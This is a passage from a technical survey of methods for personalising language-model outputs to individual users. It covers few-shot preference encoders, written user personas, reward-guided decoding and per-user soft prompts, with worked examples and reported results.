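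They also show why some answers are worth much more than others. Suppose there are two equally common types of user, who disagree on a share $c$ of all pairs and always answer consistently. An answer reveals the user's type only if the types disagree on that pair. Otherwise the system has to guess, so its chance of error after one answer is $(1-c)/2$. This matches the formula that Kobalczyk and colleagues derive for normally distributed scores. After $n$ independent answers the chance is

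$$\frac{(1-c)^n}{2}.$$

Ten answers reduce the error to 0.05% when $c=0.5$, but only to 30% when $c=0.05$. Tests that keep only conflicting pairs therefore make users look much easier to identify than they are from ordinary conversations. Agreement also weakens the population stage. An encoder trained on data in which half the pairs conflicted was much worse at telling the types apart than encoders trained on data in which 75% or 100% did.

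### Why more answers may stop helping

In PReF's comparison, VPL scored the same with 20 answers as with 10, while PReF's fitted vector kept improving. No experiment described here isolates the cause, but the way encoders work suggests several possible causes.

Averaging discards the number of answers. Suppose the user in the earlier worked example gave the same four answers ten times. The average encoding would stay the same, so a neural process would produce the same vector. Logistic regression with $\lambda=1$ would move the weights from $(0.63,-0.68)$ to $(1.87,-2.34)$, because 40 answers are stronger evidence than four. VPL's attention layer also takes weighted averages, so it may have a similar weakness.

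An encoder is also trained on contexts of limited size, at most ten pairs in the language experiments above, so twenty pairs from a new user make a longer context than any it saw in training. If it never learned to extract some aspect of taste, further answers about that aspect won't help. With more answers, a fitted vector instead approaches the best weights that its base rewards allow.

A plateau can also be harmless. If the population consists of two types, the system has nothing more to learn once it has recognised the user's type. To tell these cases apart, a developer could fit a vector to the same answers and check whether it keeps improving.

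### FSPO: the examples stay in the context

A language model can serve as the encoder, because it already reads examples in its prompt. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) place a user's labelled pairs before the new question and train the model to use them. *FSPO* treats each user as a task, as Meta Reward Modeling does, but requires no gradient step for a new user. The examples take the place of the user vector. Eight yes-or-no labels on a fixed set of pairs can distinguish at most $2^8=256$ kinds of user.

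Let $C_i$ be the labelled pairs from user $i$. For another pair from the same user, define

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,C_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x,C_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,C_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x,C_i)}.$$

The preferred version of FSPO minimises the IPO loss, $\big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, which is smallest when the gap $h$ equals $\frac{1}{2\beta}$. The DPO loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap grows.

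To create the synthetic training data, language models wrote the personas, questions and answers, then chose between the answers as each persona would. Singh and colleagues found that many personas were too vague to produce consistent labels. A persona with no stated diet might choose vegan recipes once and a steakhouse the next time. They therefore had GPT-4o add details until each persona gave clear answers. This reduced the entropy of repeated labels from 0.64 to 0.13, where a coin flip would give 0.69.

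In the optional first step, the model writes a description of the user from the examples. It then answers with that description in its context. The table shows how often a language model given the persona preferred each method's answers to those of the original Llama 3.2 3B model. The test covers general questions from synthetic users.

| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model with the examples in its prompt | 63.2 |
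| VPL | 67.3 |
| IPO | 72.4 |
| FSPO | 82.6 |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3 |
| Original model given the true persona | 90.9 |

The row labelled IPO is presumably ordinary preference training without the user's examples. If so, more than half of FSPO's advantage over the original model comes from training that would help every user, and the examples add about ten points. The win rate rose from 65.7% with one example to 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight, with no sign of levelling off.

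Singh and colleagues also recruited 50 people, who labelled some pairs and then compared answers to 11 new questions. Participants preferred FSPO to the original model 68% of the time, and to a model fine-tuned on the diverse synthetic answers 72% of the time. The study didn't compare FSPO with pooled preference training, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from personalisation.

### User descriptions that people can read

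FSPO's written description of the user can replace a vector, and people can read and correct it. In one published example, the true persona is a travel blogger who values long-term financial security, but the generated description emphasises human connection and nature over material wealth. An error like this would be hard to spot in a list of 1,024 numbers.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, write the description without computing gradients or training any weights. A language model first guesses which response the user chose in each pair and explains why, and the method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses. The method repeats this on ten random subsets of the pairs and keeps the explanations that best help predict the same user's other choices. The model writes a short persona from these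 explanations. The method then searches in a similar way for the past pairs most useful as examples. It calls the language model many times for each user, so it is not a single pass.

Ryan and colleagues tested this on users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They kept questions that invite personal answers and pairs of responses on which judges (language models prompted to pick the better response) disagreed. The table gives accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

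| Method | Chatbot Arena (%) | PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without user information | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6 | 55.2 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3 | 64.3 |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7 | 62.7 |

The pooled reward model beat every other personalised method by at least six points, and adding SynthesizeMe to it made no clear difference. The comparison somewhat favours the pooled model because it trained on the full, unfiltered datasets. Still, a developer with plenty of pooled data would have gained little from these personalisation methods.

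The persona may also matter less than the examples. On Chatbot Arena, a 70-billion-parameter judge was 53.7% accurate with personas alone, 62.0% with examples alone, and 62.0% with both. The large model's personas matched what PRISM participants had said they wanted 56% of the time, while personas from randomly chosen other users matched 46–47% of the time. The same judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each added pair, up to 15.

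Text also has the advantage that any language model can read it, whereas a vector works only with the network trained to use it. Ryan and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini predicted preferences better with prompts written by a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters.

*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to summarize whatever is known about a user, so that the summary helps a generator match that user's preferences. The model writes several candidate summaries for each user. POPI calculates the DPO loss for each candidate on the user's labelled pairs, adding the summary to the generator's prompt but not to the reference model's. Reinforcement learning then makes low-loss summaries more likely. The generator stays frozen in this stage. If it is also the reference model, the loss depends only on how far the summary shifts probability toward the response the user chose.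 An optional second stage fine-tunes the generator to make better use of the summaries.

A KL penalty keeps the summary writer close to its original behaviour and also made the summaries shorter. The summaries take up less of the prompt than a user's raw history. The researchers report that the same summaries also improved personalisation in other frozen models, including commercial ones available only through an API.

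### A learned prompt that did not transfer between users

POPI trains the weights of the model that writes the summary. Freezing all weights and optimising only the instructions for writing the summary takes less compute, but Byrne, Dylan and colleagues reported in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (September 2026) that this did not work with their method, MUSE.

MUSE starts from a handwritten prompt that tells a frozen Qwen3 model how to turn a user's history into a persona. A language model repeatedly criticises and rewrites this prompt to improve average accuracy across a group of training users. The version that performed best on 30 other users was then tested on 200 new users in each of two tasks. The tasks were to predict the category a user would assign to an item and to predict a user's rating of a product.

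The handwritten prompt scored slightly higher than the optimised one on both tasks. Byrne and colleagues also optimised a prompt on mismatched data, where each training user's persona came from someone else's history. This prompt did about as well as the one optimised on correctly matched data, so the optimisation had evidently not learned how to adapt to individuals. On the rating task, showing the model relevant past ratings by the same user gave an average error 0.175 lower than MUSE's.

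They blame the training objective. Replacing a user's history with someone else's changed the score used to select prompts by only 3.3 percentage points on the category task, which was not statistically significant. An objective that barely depends on whose history the model reads can improve the general wording of a prompt, but it provides little training signal for personalisation. The result resembles posterior collapse, though here the information about the user is lost in the optimisation rather than in the reward network.

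The evidence for this explanation is limited, however, because the study has only 30 users. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.3-point difference runs from −5.0 to +11.7 points, so a substantial effect is still possible. The study also covers only one method for rewriting prompts and one frozen model, and its labels are categories and ratings, not preference pairs. Past ratings clearly helped, so the study doesn't show that personalisation fails with frozen models. It also doesn't show that training weights, as FSPO and POPI do, would fail in the same way.

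The mismatched-user control would also be useful for other methods. Ryan and colleagues optimised SynthesizeMe's persona-writing prompt on PRISM and found that it also worked on Chatbot Arena. The version optimised with a 70-billion-parameter model raised the smaller judge's accuracy from 57.9% to 61.6%, but each figure has a margin of error of about four points. Optimising the prompt on mismatched histories would show whether such a gain comes from better personalisation or just better instructions.

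## Using a personal reward to choose or guide a frozen model's text

A fitted user vector, combined with the base rewards, scores a finished response but doesn't write one. A system can use the score to choose among several complete responses from a frozen language model, as in best-of-N, or to adjust the probability of each token while the model writes.

### Best-of-N for two users

Suppose the model writes four responses to the same prompt, and the base rewards are again detail and formality. One user, with vector $(1,-1)$, likes detail and dislikes formality. The other, with vector $(-0.5,1)$, prefers brief, formal answers. The last column uses a pooled vector of $(1,1)$.

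| Response | Detail | Formality | First user | Second user | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **3** |
| B | 1.5 | −0.5 | **2** | −1.25 | 1 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | **1.25** | 2 |
| D | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The first user gets B and the second gets C, whereas the pooled reward would have given both A. Personalising the choice adds only one weighted sum per response.

Best-of-N needs only the language model's text, so it works with commercial models available only through an API. Its drawback is having to generate and score N responses to deliver one. Increasing N also brings diminishing returns. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 responses scores on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 scores 1.8 above and the best of 64 scores 2.3 above.

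Best-of-N also can't return a kind of response that the model never writes, so Shenfeld and colleagues made the candidates more varied in their study with volunteers. They had GPT-4o revise a baseline answer several times, each time according to randomly chosen traits such as "humorous" or "concise". They then used the user's fitted reward to pick one of the revisions.

### Steering each token with a value estimate

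Best-of-N discards all but one of the responses it generates. In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) apply the reward while the model is still writing. Since a reward model scores only complete responses, they train a second network to estimate the value of an unfinished response, which is the average reward the response would earn if the frozen model completed it. They train this network on the frozen model's own responses and their rewards.

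Let $\pi_0(a\mid s)$ be the frozen model's probability of adding token $a$ to the text so far, $s$, and let $V(s,a)$ be the value after adding it. The new probability is

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_0(a\mid s)\, e^{\alpha V(s,a)},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a letter can open with "Dear", at 70%, or "Hi", at 30%, and the value for the first user above is 0.5 after "Dear" and 1.5 after "Hi". With $\alpha=1$ the probability of "Hi" rises to 54%, and with $\alpha=3$ it rises to 90%.

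This formula is close to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with $\alpha$ in place of $1/\beta$. The exact solution multiplies a token's probability by the average of $e^{\alpha r}$ over all possible endings, while this formula multiplies it by $e$ to the power of $\alpha$ times the average reward. If a token leads to rewards of 0 and 2 equally often and $\alpha=1$, the exact factor is 4.2 and this formula gives 2.7.

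The simpler formula has a large advantage for personalisation because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. If a user's reward is $w^\top R$, the user's value is $\sum_b w_b V_b$, where $V_b$ is the value for base reward $b$. A developer can therefore train the value estimates once for each base reward and combine them for any new user vector. Han and colleagues did this with three qualities of summaries, combining separately trained estimates only during generation, and improved all three at once.

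A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so Han and colleagues estimate values only for the $k$ most likely ones and assign the average of those values to the rest. If a token takes $m$ operations in the language model and $n$ in the value network, the computation for a response is proportional to $m+kn$. For best-of-N with a reward model of size $n$, it is proportional to $N(m+n)$. With $k=20$ and a value network as large as the language model, a steered response takes 21 times as much computation as an ordinary one. With a 1-billion-parameter value network and a 7-billion-parameter language model, it takes about four times as much. Separate networks for several base rewards would add more computation, although one network could output all the values.

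GPT-4 rated the steered summaries about equal to those from best-of-128, which needed at least six times as much computation. In a chat test, the model steered with the 1-billion-parameter network still beat the unsteered model 68% of the time.

The method needs token probabilities but not the model's weights. Han and colleagues steered GPT-3.5 using only the five most likely tokens that its API returned at each step. This presumably takes a separate request for every token, which would make long responses slow.

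Shenfeld and colleagues used this method to apply PReF's personal rewards to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After ten answers from each user, language models role-playing as PRISM participants preferred the resulting responses to the original model's 80.2% of the time. Responses generated using the instructions that the real participants had written for a chatbot won only 61.9% of the time.

### PAD: steering from a written preference

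Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, obtain token-level rewards by comparing two versions of a language model, much as DPO does. One version is the original and the other has had preference training. For each possible next token, each version computes a list of features, $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ or $\ell_\theta$, that stand in for its log-probability. The system takes the ten tokens that the frozen model considers most likely and picks the one with the highest

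$$\log \pi_0(a\mid s) + \alpha\, w^\top\big(\ell_\theta(s,a)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big).$$

In PAD, the user vector $w$ comes from a preference stated in words, such as "expert and comprehensive". Its results therefore show how well steering works, but not how well a system can learn a vector from a few choices.

On one GPU, a test took 256 seconds with PAD and 120 seconds without it, and PAD used twice the memory. Best-of-10 with the same reward took 1,250 seconds. It raised the humour score from −0.92 to only −0.78, while PAD raised it to 0.82. The frozen model probably wrote few funny responses for best-of-10 to choose from. On harmlessness, best-of-10 scored slightly higher than PAD.

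Writing the preference into the prompt is much simpler than using PAD and came close to matching it. On one of the two test sets, when each response had one preference to satisfy, GPT-4 preferred PAD's responses to the original model's 84% of the time, compared with 78% for prompting. Steering may be more useful for preferences that people can't easily put into words.

### Drift: ready-made attributes instead of learned rewards

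Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, need no population stage. They start from a list of about 40 attributes, such as "emotional" and "concise", and score each one by giving a small language model two different instructions. The neutral instruction $c_0$ is "You are an AI assistant", and the instruction for attribute $i$, $c_i$, might be "You are an emotional AI assistant". The attribute's base reward is

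$$R_i(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{small}}(y\mid x,c_i)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(y\mid x,c_0)}.$$

A response scores highly on "emotional" if that instruction makes it more likely.

Drift fits the user vector by adding up the differences in these scores between chosen and rejected responses and scaling the total to length 1. The result points in the same direction as one gradient step from zero in logistic regression. In the earlier four-answer example, the differences add up to $(2,-2)$, so the vector is about $(0.71,-0.71)$. A new answer only adds another term to the sum. One PRISM participant who used chatbots for language learning had a strong positive weight on "concise" and a negative one on "old-fashioned".

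While the model writes, Drift keeps the seven attributes with the largest weights $w_i$, positive or negative, and changes the raw score $h$ of every possible next token to

$$h + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i\,(h_i-h_0),$$

where $h_i$ and $h_0$ are the small model's scores under the two instructions. Both models must divide text into the same tokens. The small model runs once for each attribute and once for the neutral instruction, so a 1-billion-parameter model steering an 8-billion-parameter one roughly doubles the computation.

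Kim and colleagues tested Drift on simulated personas with 100 labelled pairs each. GPT-4 preferred Drift's responses to the original model's 63% of the time, compared with 54% for best-of-10. The best-of-10 system used a reward model trained on each persona's 100 pairs, so Drift's advantage may come from its better reward as much as from steering. On six PRISM participants, Drift also predicted choices better than separately trained reward models, which did little better than chance.

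| Method | What it needs from the language model | Work for one response |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Text | N responses and N scores |
| Value-augmented sampling | Probabilities of likely next tokens | One response, with $k$ value estimates per token |
| PAD | Probabilities of likely next tokens | One response, at about twice the usual time and memory |
| Drift | Scores for all tokens, and a small model with the same tokens | One response, with eight small-model runs per token |

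Bose and colleagues point to an alternative that needs no search. A developer trains one language model for each base reward and combines them according to the user's weights. This moves the computation into training and requires the service to store several language models.

### A ranker that reads the generator's own states

If a service generates many responses, scoring them can take as much compute as writing them. *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, published in September 2026, reduces the compute needed for scoring by using a ranker with 2.8 million parameters. The ranker takes as input the final-layer activations that a frozen 7-billion-parameter Qwen model computes for the prompt, the user's profile and the response. The activations for the profile text represent the user, so the ranker has no separately fitted user vector.

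To train the ranker, the researchers generated 64 responses per prompt and compared each with what the user had written, using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The ranker scored 64 responses in 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for an average 8-billion-parameter reward model. The ranker is this fast only if the service saves the activations during generation. The researchers' code recomputed them, which added about 0.13 seconds. Generating the 64 responses took 0.65 seconds for short texts and about 11 seconds for long ones. The method requires access to the model's activations, which commercial APIs don't usually provide.

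The researchers compared personalised rewards on explanations of why a product or place suits a user, with the user's own review-style text as the reference. PAL, VPL, PReF, LoRe, SynthesizeMe and GPO learned from comparisons based on up to eight of each user's past interactions. GPO (group preference optimisation) is a network that predicts a user's further preferences from their labelled examples. The ranker received only the user's profile. The table shows ROUGE-L, multiplied by 100, for the response each method chose from the same 64 candidates.

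| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 26.9 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| Ranker | 26.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| VPL | 26.3 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| PAL | 26.0 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| PReF | 26.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| LoRe | 25.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| SynthesizeMe | 19.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

These differences barely measure personalisation. When the researchers gave each user another user's fitted vector or examples, the trained methods' scores changed by at most 0.08 on the table's scale. They explain that the prompt already contained the user's profile, so every candidate was personalised. The methods differed mainly in how well they recognised text that resembled a typical reference.

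ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of what a user wants. If the reference is "great pasta, slow service", then "great pasta, fast service" matches three of its four words in order, while "slow service, great pasta" matches only two. The first candidate scores higher even though it reverses the complaint. The preferences that the other methods learned also came from ROUGE-L, not from users' choices. The ranker did better than general reward models on BLEU as well, a measure it wasn't trained on, but BLEU also counts shared words. The researchers leave a human study for future work.

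They also measured how much a perfect selector could gain by choosing the response with the highest ROUGE-L. This score kept rising as the number of candidates increased to 64 on all nine datasets, while the best general reward model captured at most 23% of the possible gain. They conclude that the frozen model already writes well-personalised responses, but that these are hard to find. That may be partly true, but the highest of 64 noisy scores will be high even if none of the responses suits the user especially well.

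The ranker can also steer a single response by adjusting tokens when the model is uncertain. On short texts and long answers, this did about as well on average as choosing among two to four responses. But changing the steering strength from 1 to 10 hardly affected the scores, so much of the gain may come from always taking the highest-scoring token instead of sampling.

### When search exploits the reward's errors

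Every method above looks for text with a high estimated reward, but an estimate from ten answers contains errors. In the earlier noisy-answer example, one mistaken choice changed the first user's vector from $(1,-1)$ to $(0.5,0)$. With that vector, best-of-4 picks response A from the table above, whose true reward is 1. A fifth response with detail 3 and formality 4 would have the highest estimated reward, 1.5, but a true reward of −1. A larger pool is more likely to contain such a response.

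More search can improve the result for the user even as the estimated reward becomes more inflated. Suppose true rewards and estimation errors are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Of 4 responses, the one with the highest estimated reward then has an average estimated reward of 1.5 and an average true reward of 0.7. With 64 responses, these averages rise to 3.3 and 1.7.

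The true reward can fall when the errors are larger for unusual responses. This is likely when a user has given few answers, because people usually compare ordinary responses. Suppose a user's ideal summary has 60 words, but all ten of their comparisons involve shorter ones. The system learns that longer is better, and an extensive search may return a summary of 500 words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes more generally that optimisation can concentrate on responses whose rewards are overestimated, even if the reward model is accurate on average.

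Search can also exploit errors in the base rewards. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that reward models can become biased toward long responses.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect for pooled rewards in 2023. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that too much optimisation can lower quality as judged by a stronger reward model, with both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. None of the studies described here does the same for personal rewards, which would mean fitting a reward on about ten answers and measuring how much users like the chosen response as N grows.

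Kim and colleagues' experiment with 100 pairs per persona comes closest to testing whether stronger optimisation against a user vector's reward does more harm. Reinforcement learning against each persona's reward model produced responses that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's only 45% of the time, compared with 54% for best-of-10. Stronger optimisation may explain the difference, but the two methods differ in other ways, and unstable training could also explain it. The reward model was also a whole network trained on one persona, and it may make different errors from a short user vector.

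Tests without fitted user vectors show similar signs. In *PAD*, helpfulness and harmlessness scores fell once the steering became too strong. In Han and colleagues' test of concise summaries, reinforcement learning earned a higher reward than value-augmented sampling, but GPT-4 preferred the summaries from value-augmented sampling 56% of the time.

Measuring the effect properly would require asking the same users to judge newly generated responses. Bose and colleagues point out that existing datasets don't allow this. Language models are an imperfect substitute for those users. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, predicted personal preferences with less than 76% accuracy in every subject area.

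A developer can limit the damage by using a small N or weak steering until a user has given more answers. Another option follows from the worst-case rule of Park and colleagues. It subtracts a penalty from each response's score that grows with the uncertainty about the user's weights:

$$\hat w^\top d - c\,\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the fitted vector, $d$ is the difference in base rewards between the response and the model's default answer, $H$ is the Hessian from the user stage, and $c$ sets the degree of caution. In the example with the mistaken answer, suppose the default answer has base rewards of zero, $\lambda=1$ and $c=0.25$. The fifth response's score then drops from 1.5 to 0.49 and A's drops from 1 to 0.55, so the system returns A. The penalty accounts only for uncertainty in the user vector, not for errors in the base rewards.

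## Soft prompts and steering directions for individual users

A user vector can also act on the language model directly, without a reward model. It can enter with the input as a soft prompt or at an inner layer as a steering direction. Either way, the service generates one response instead of searching among many, so it needs little more computation than ordinary generation.

*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) proposed a separate learned prefix for each user of one unchanged model. Because only the prefixes differ, a server can process many users' requests in one batch. It can also remove a user by deleting their prefix. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes prefix-tuning, which adds learned vectors at every layer, from prompt tuning, which adds them only to the input embeddings. The soft prompts below use prompt tuning, the simpler method.

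A soft prompt takes effect through attention. In each attention head, a token's output is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens up to that point. If a soft token receives a share $\lambda$ of the weight, the output changes from $o$ to

$$(1-\lambda)\,o + \lambda\, v_p,$$

where $v_p$ is the vector that the head computes from the soft token. The share $\lambda$ depends on the rest of the text, so the same soft prompt can affect one request strongly and another hardly at all. A steering direction usually adds the same vector whatever the request.

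### P-RLHF: soft prompts trained together with the model

P-RLHF, the framework of Li and colleagues, uses a user's identity to look up an embedding of ten soft tokens, which it puts before all other input to the model. Each token has 4,096 numbers, so the embedding has 40,960 numbers per user. If there is also a description of the user, P-RLHF includes it as ordinary text.

The embedding $e_i$ of user $i$ takes one of two forms:

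$$e_i = e_0 + o_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad e_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,V_k.$$

In the individual form, $e_0$ is a generic embedding that all users share and $o_i$ is the user's own offset. In the cluster form, $V_1,\dots,V_K$ are a shared bank of complete soft prompts, and each user has only the $K$ weights $w_{i,k}$. With $K=10$, a user needs ten numbers instead of 40,960. This is the weighted sum from LoRe with soft prompts in place of base rewards. But the language model isn't linear, so its output for a weighted sum of prompts isn't the weighted sum of its outputs for each prompt, and fitting the weights is no longer logistic regression.

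The training loss, P-DPO, applies the DPO loss twice to every preference pair. For an embedding $e$, let

$$m_\theta(e) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x,e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x,e)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

This is the reward gap implied by the model when it reads $e$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\log\sigma\big(m_\theta(e_i)\big) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(m_\theta(e_0)\big)\Big].$$

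The first term fits the pair with the embedding of the user who labelled it. The second fits the same pair as if the labeller were unknown, which trains $e_0$ to represent the pooled preference. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in their main experiments.

On the length test, the embedding improved the ranking of summaries and also changed what the model wrote. For the three simulated workers who always prefer the shorter summary, the model wrote only empty summaries on 50 sampled posts. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the model had extended the preference beyond its training examples. An empty summary is correct under the simulated rule, but it would presumably annoy a real person who had picked the shorter of two summaries a few times.

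The table shows how often versions of P-DPO ranked summaries correctly for the ten seen workers.

| Version | All (%) | Prefer long (%) | Prefer short (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 58.9 | 74.8 | 25.1 |
| Individual, ten soft tokens | 91.0 | 89.3 | 94.4 |
| Individual, one soft token | 88.8 | 85.9 | 94.2 |
| Individual, no generic term ($\alpha=1$) | 93.5 | 92.4 | 95.2 |
| Cluster, $K=5$ | 91.1 | 89.2 | 94.8 |
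| Cluster, $K=2$ | 72.8 | 82.3 | 51.2 |

One soft token worked nearly as well as ten. Dropping the generic term slightly improved accuracy for workers seen in training, but made accuracy for new workers fluctuate widely during training. The result for $K=2$ is surprising, because the data contains only two kinds of worker, so two shared prompts should be enough. Li and colleagues attribute the gain from more clusters to greater flexibility. Training may also have got stuck, as often happens when base rewards and weights are trained jointly.

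The second test used six synthetic profiles in opposed pairs, such as "concise" and "very informative", and treated each profile as one user. GPT-4 labelled between 8,200 and 9,400 comparisons per profile, far more than a real user would. When GPT-4 judged new responses according to each profile, it preferred P-DPO to pooled DPO 91% of the time and to the original model 89% of the time. Pooled DPO is a weak baseline here because the preferences of opposed profiles largely cancel out when they have similar amounts of data. When the original model had the profile written into its prompt, GPT-4 preferred P-DPO 70% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for the "very informative" profile. The prompted model had no training on these preferences, so even the 70% partly measures the effect of training.

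For PRISM, every model, including pooled DPO, also received the participant's survey answers as text. GPT-4o compared responses in the role of the participant. P-DPO won 62–66% of comparisons with pooled DPO and 61–62% of comparisons with the response the participant had originally chosen, depending on the form of the embedding.

This is weak evidence for the user vector. The test had only 76 samples, so each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. Li and colleagues count a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models would both score above 50% if there were any ties. Ten of the 20 participants were unseen users, who had no embedding of their own. Without the survey text, the cluster version won 51% of comparisons on the same 20 participants but 65% on a random sample of 70. In the later *PRISM-X* experiment, real people judged models of this kind.

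In these tests, P-DPO trained LoRA weights in the language model along with the embeddings, so the model wasn't frozen. Li and colleagues report that the embeddings made up less than a tenth of the trained parameters in the ten-cluster version, and LoRA weights made up the rest. The embeddings therefore suit a model that has learned to respond to them, and the tests didn't measure how well they would steer the original model.

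P-RLHF has no user stage, so an unseen user gets only $e_0$, plus a text description if there is one. After the population stage, a developer could freeze everything else and fit only the new user's offset, or only the user's $K$ weights in the cluster form. Li and colleagues' experiments don't include this step.

### Embedding-to-Prefix: a soft token from an existing user vector

Many services already have a vector for each user, which they learned from clicks or listening and use for recommendations. Huber, Fazelnia and colleagues (2025), in *Embedding-to-Prefix*, translate such a vector $c$ into one soft token for a frozen language model:

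$$p = \text{LayerNorm}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_1 c)\big)\,W_2 + b.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and LayerNorm rescales the result. Training adjusts only this small network. The error signal passes back through the frozen language model, so the network learns which soft tokens make that model produce the right text for each user.

At Spotify, $c$ has 120 numbers and changes as a person listens. The soft token changes with it, and retraining is necessary only if the service substantially alters its user vectors. New users need no fitting either, if the service has a vector for them. People with similar habits get similar soft tokens, so the network can use what it learned from one listener when it serves another.

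The researchers tested the method on dialogue with assigned personas, personalised news headlines, playlists and podcast recommendations, and reported gains over unpersonalised models. For tasks with click data, training maximises the sum of $y\log p_\theta + \alpha(1-y)\log(1-p_\theta)$, where $y$ is 1 if the user engaged with an item and 0 otherwise, $p_\theta$ is the predicted probability of engagement, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of items the user ignored. None of the tasks uses preference pairs about a chatbot's answers. Listening history may predict which podcast someone wants next much better than it predicts how many caveats they like in an answer.

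Freezing the language model seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on such tasks. *User-LLM* (2024) connects an encoder of people's activity histories to a language model. Training only the encoder and the connecting layers gave about the same accuracy as also training the language model. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) also keeps the model frozen and gives it two kinds of soft prompt, one computed from the user's history and the other from how that user differs from other people.

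Representing how users differ may be the hard part. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) compared several kinds of user prefix, including an embedding from VPL. The embedding did surprisingly well on personal questions but poorly on questions where users' preferences diverge. Text personas written by GPT-4 were the most robust.

### LatentPersonal: a user vector inside a shared adapter

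An ordinary LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix by the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, place a user vector $z_u$ between the two:

$$\Delta W_u = B\,\text{diag}(z_u)\,A = \sum_k z_{u,k}\; b_k a_k^\top.$$

Here $\text{diag}(z_u)$ is the diagonal matrix with the user vector on its diagonal, $b_k$ is the $k$-th column of $B$, and $a_k^\top$ is the $k$-th row of $A$. Each product $b_k a_k^\top$ is a shared change to the model, and the $k$-th entry of $z_u$ sets how strongly to apply it. The structure matches a weighted sum of base rewards, except that the shared parts change how the model writes instead of scoring what it wrote. If $z_u$ is zero, the model is unchanged.

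An encoder computes $z_u$ from a few past interactions, each consisting of a request and the response that suits the user. In the population stage, LatentPersonal splits each seen user's interactions into two sets. It computes $z_u$ from one set, applies the adapter and measures how well the adapted model predicts the responses in the other. As in VPL, a KL penalty pulls the distribution of $z_u$ toward a standard normal. This stage trains $A$, $B$ and the encoder together. Afterwards all three stay fixed, and computing a new user's vector takes one pass through the encoder.

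The table shows content personalisation scores for Llama 3.1 8B; higher is better. "Prompt" means the unadapted model reads the user's examples, and "LoRA" means fine-tuning an adapter on them.

| Dataset | No user data | Prompt, 1 | LoRA, 1 | LatentPersonal, 1 | Prompt, 8 | LoRA, 8 | LatentPersonal, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCUPID | 3.57 | 3.85 | 5.57 | 5.95 | 5.52 | 6.26 | 6.24 |
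| PRISM | 4.18 | 4.11 | 4.05 | 4.28 | 5.84 | 5.23 | 5.79 |
| PersonaMem | 5.01 | 4.87 | 5.97 | 6.14 | 6.39 | 6.40 | 6.42 |
| PIR | 4.08 | 4.19 | 4.28 | 4.38 | 6.51 | 6.67 | 6.58 |

LatentPersonal had the highest score on all four datasets with one example. With eight examples, fine-tuning an adapter did about as well on every dataset except PRISM, where putting the examples in the prompt did slightly better than LatentPersonal. PRISM is also the only one of the four described here as recording real people's choices, and a single example raised the score there by just 0.1.

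Personalisation alone is unlikely to explain the large jump on HiCUPID. One interaction can't reveal much about a person, so the adapted models probably also learned what a good answer in that dataset looks like. But some of the gain is personal, because a user's own vector worked better there than another user's vector, the average vector or a shared adapter.

Computing the vector took 0.02 seconds for one example and 0.07 seconds for eight, compared with about 0.37 seconds for fine-tuning an adapter. Removing the KL penalty lowered the one-example score on HiCUPID from 5.95 to 4.57.

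### PUMA: keeping soft prompts when the model changes

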